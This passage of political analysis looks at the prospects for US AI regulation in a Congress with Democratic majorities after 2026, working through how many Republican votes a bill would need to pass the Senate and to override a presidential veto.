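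David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, still describes AI as a rare issue on which voters in both parties want regulation. In December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that Democrats might get help from sceptical Republicans in the new Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) put the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so an AI law would need at least four Republican senators. If Trump vetoed it, overriding the veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican members of the House. Those Republicans would find it easier to act on a warning their own voters share than on one they had come to associate with the other party.
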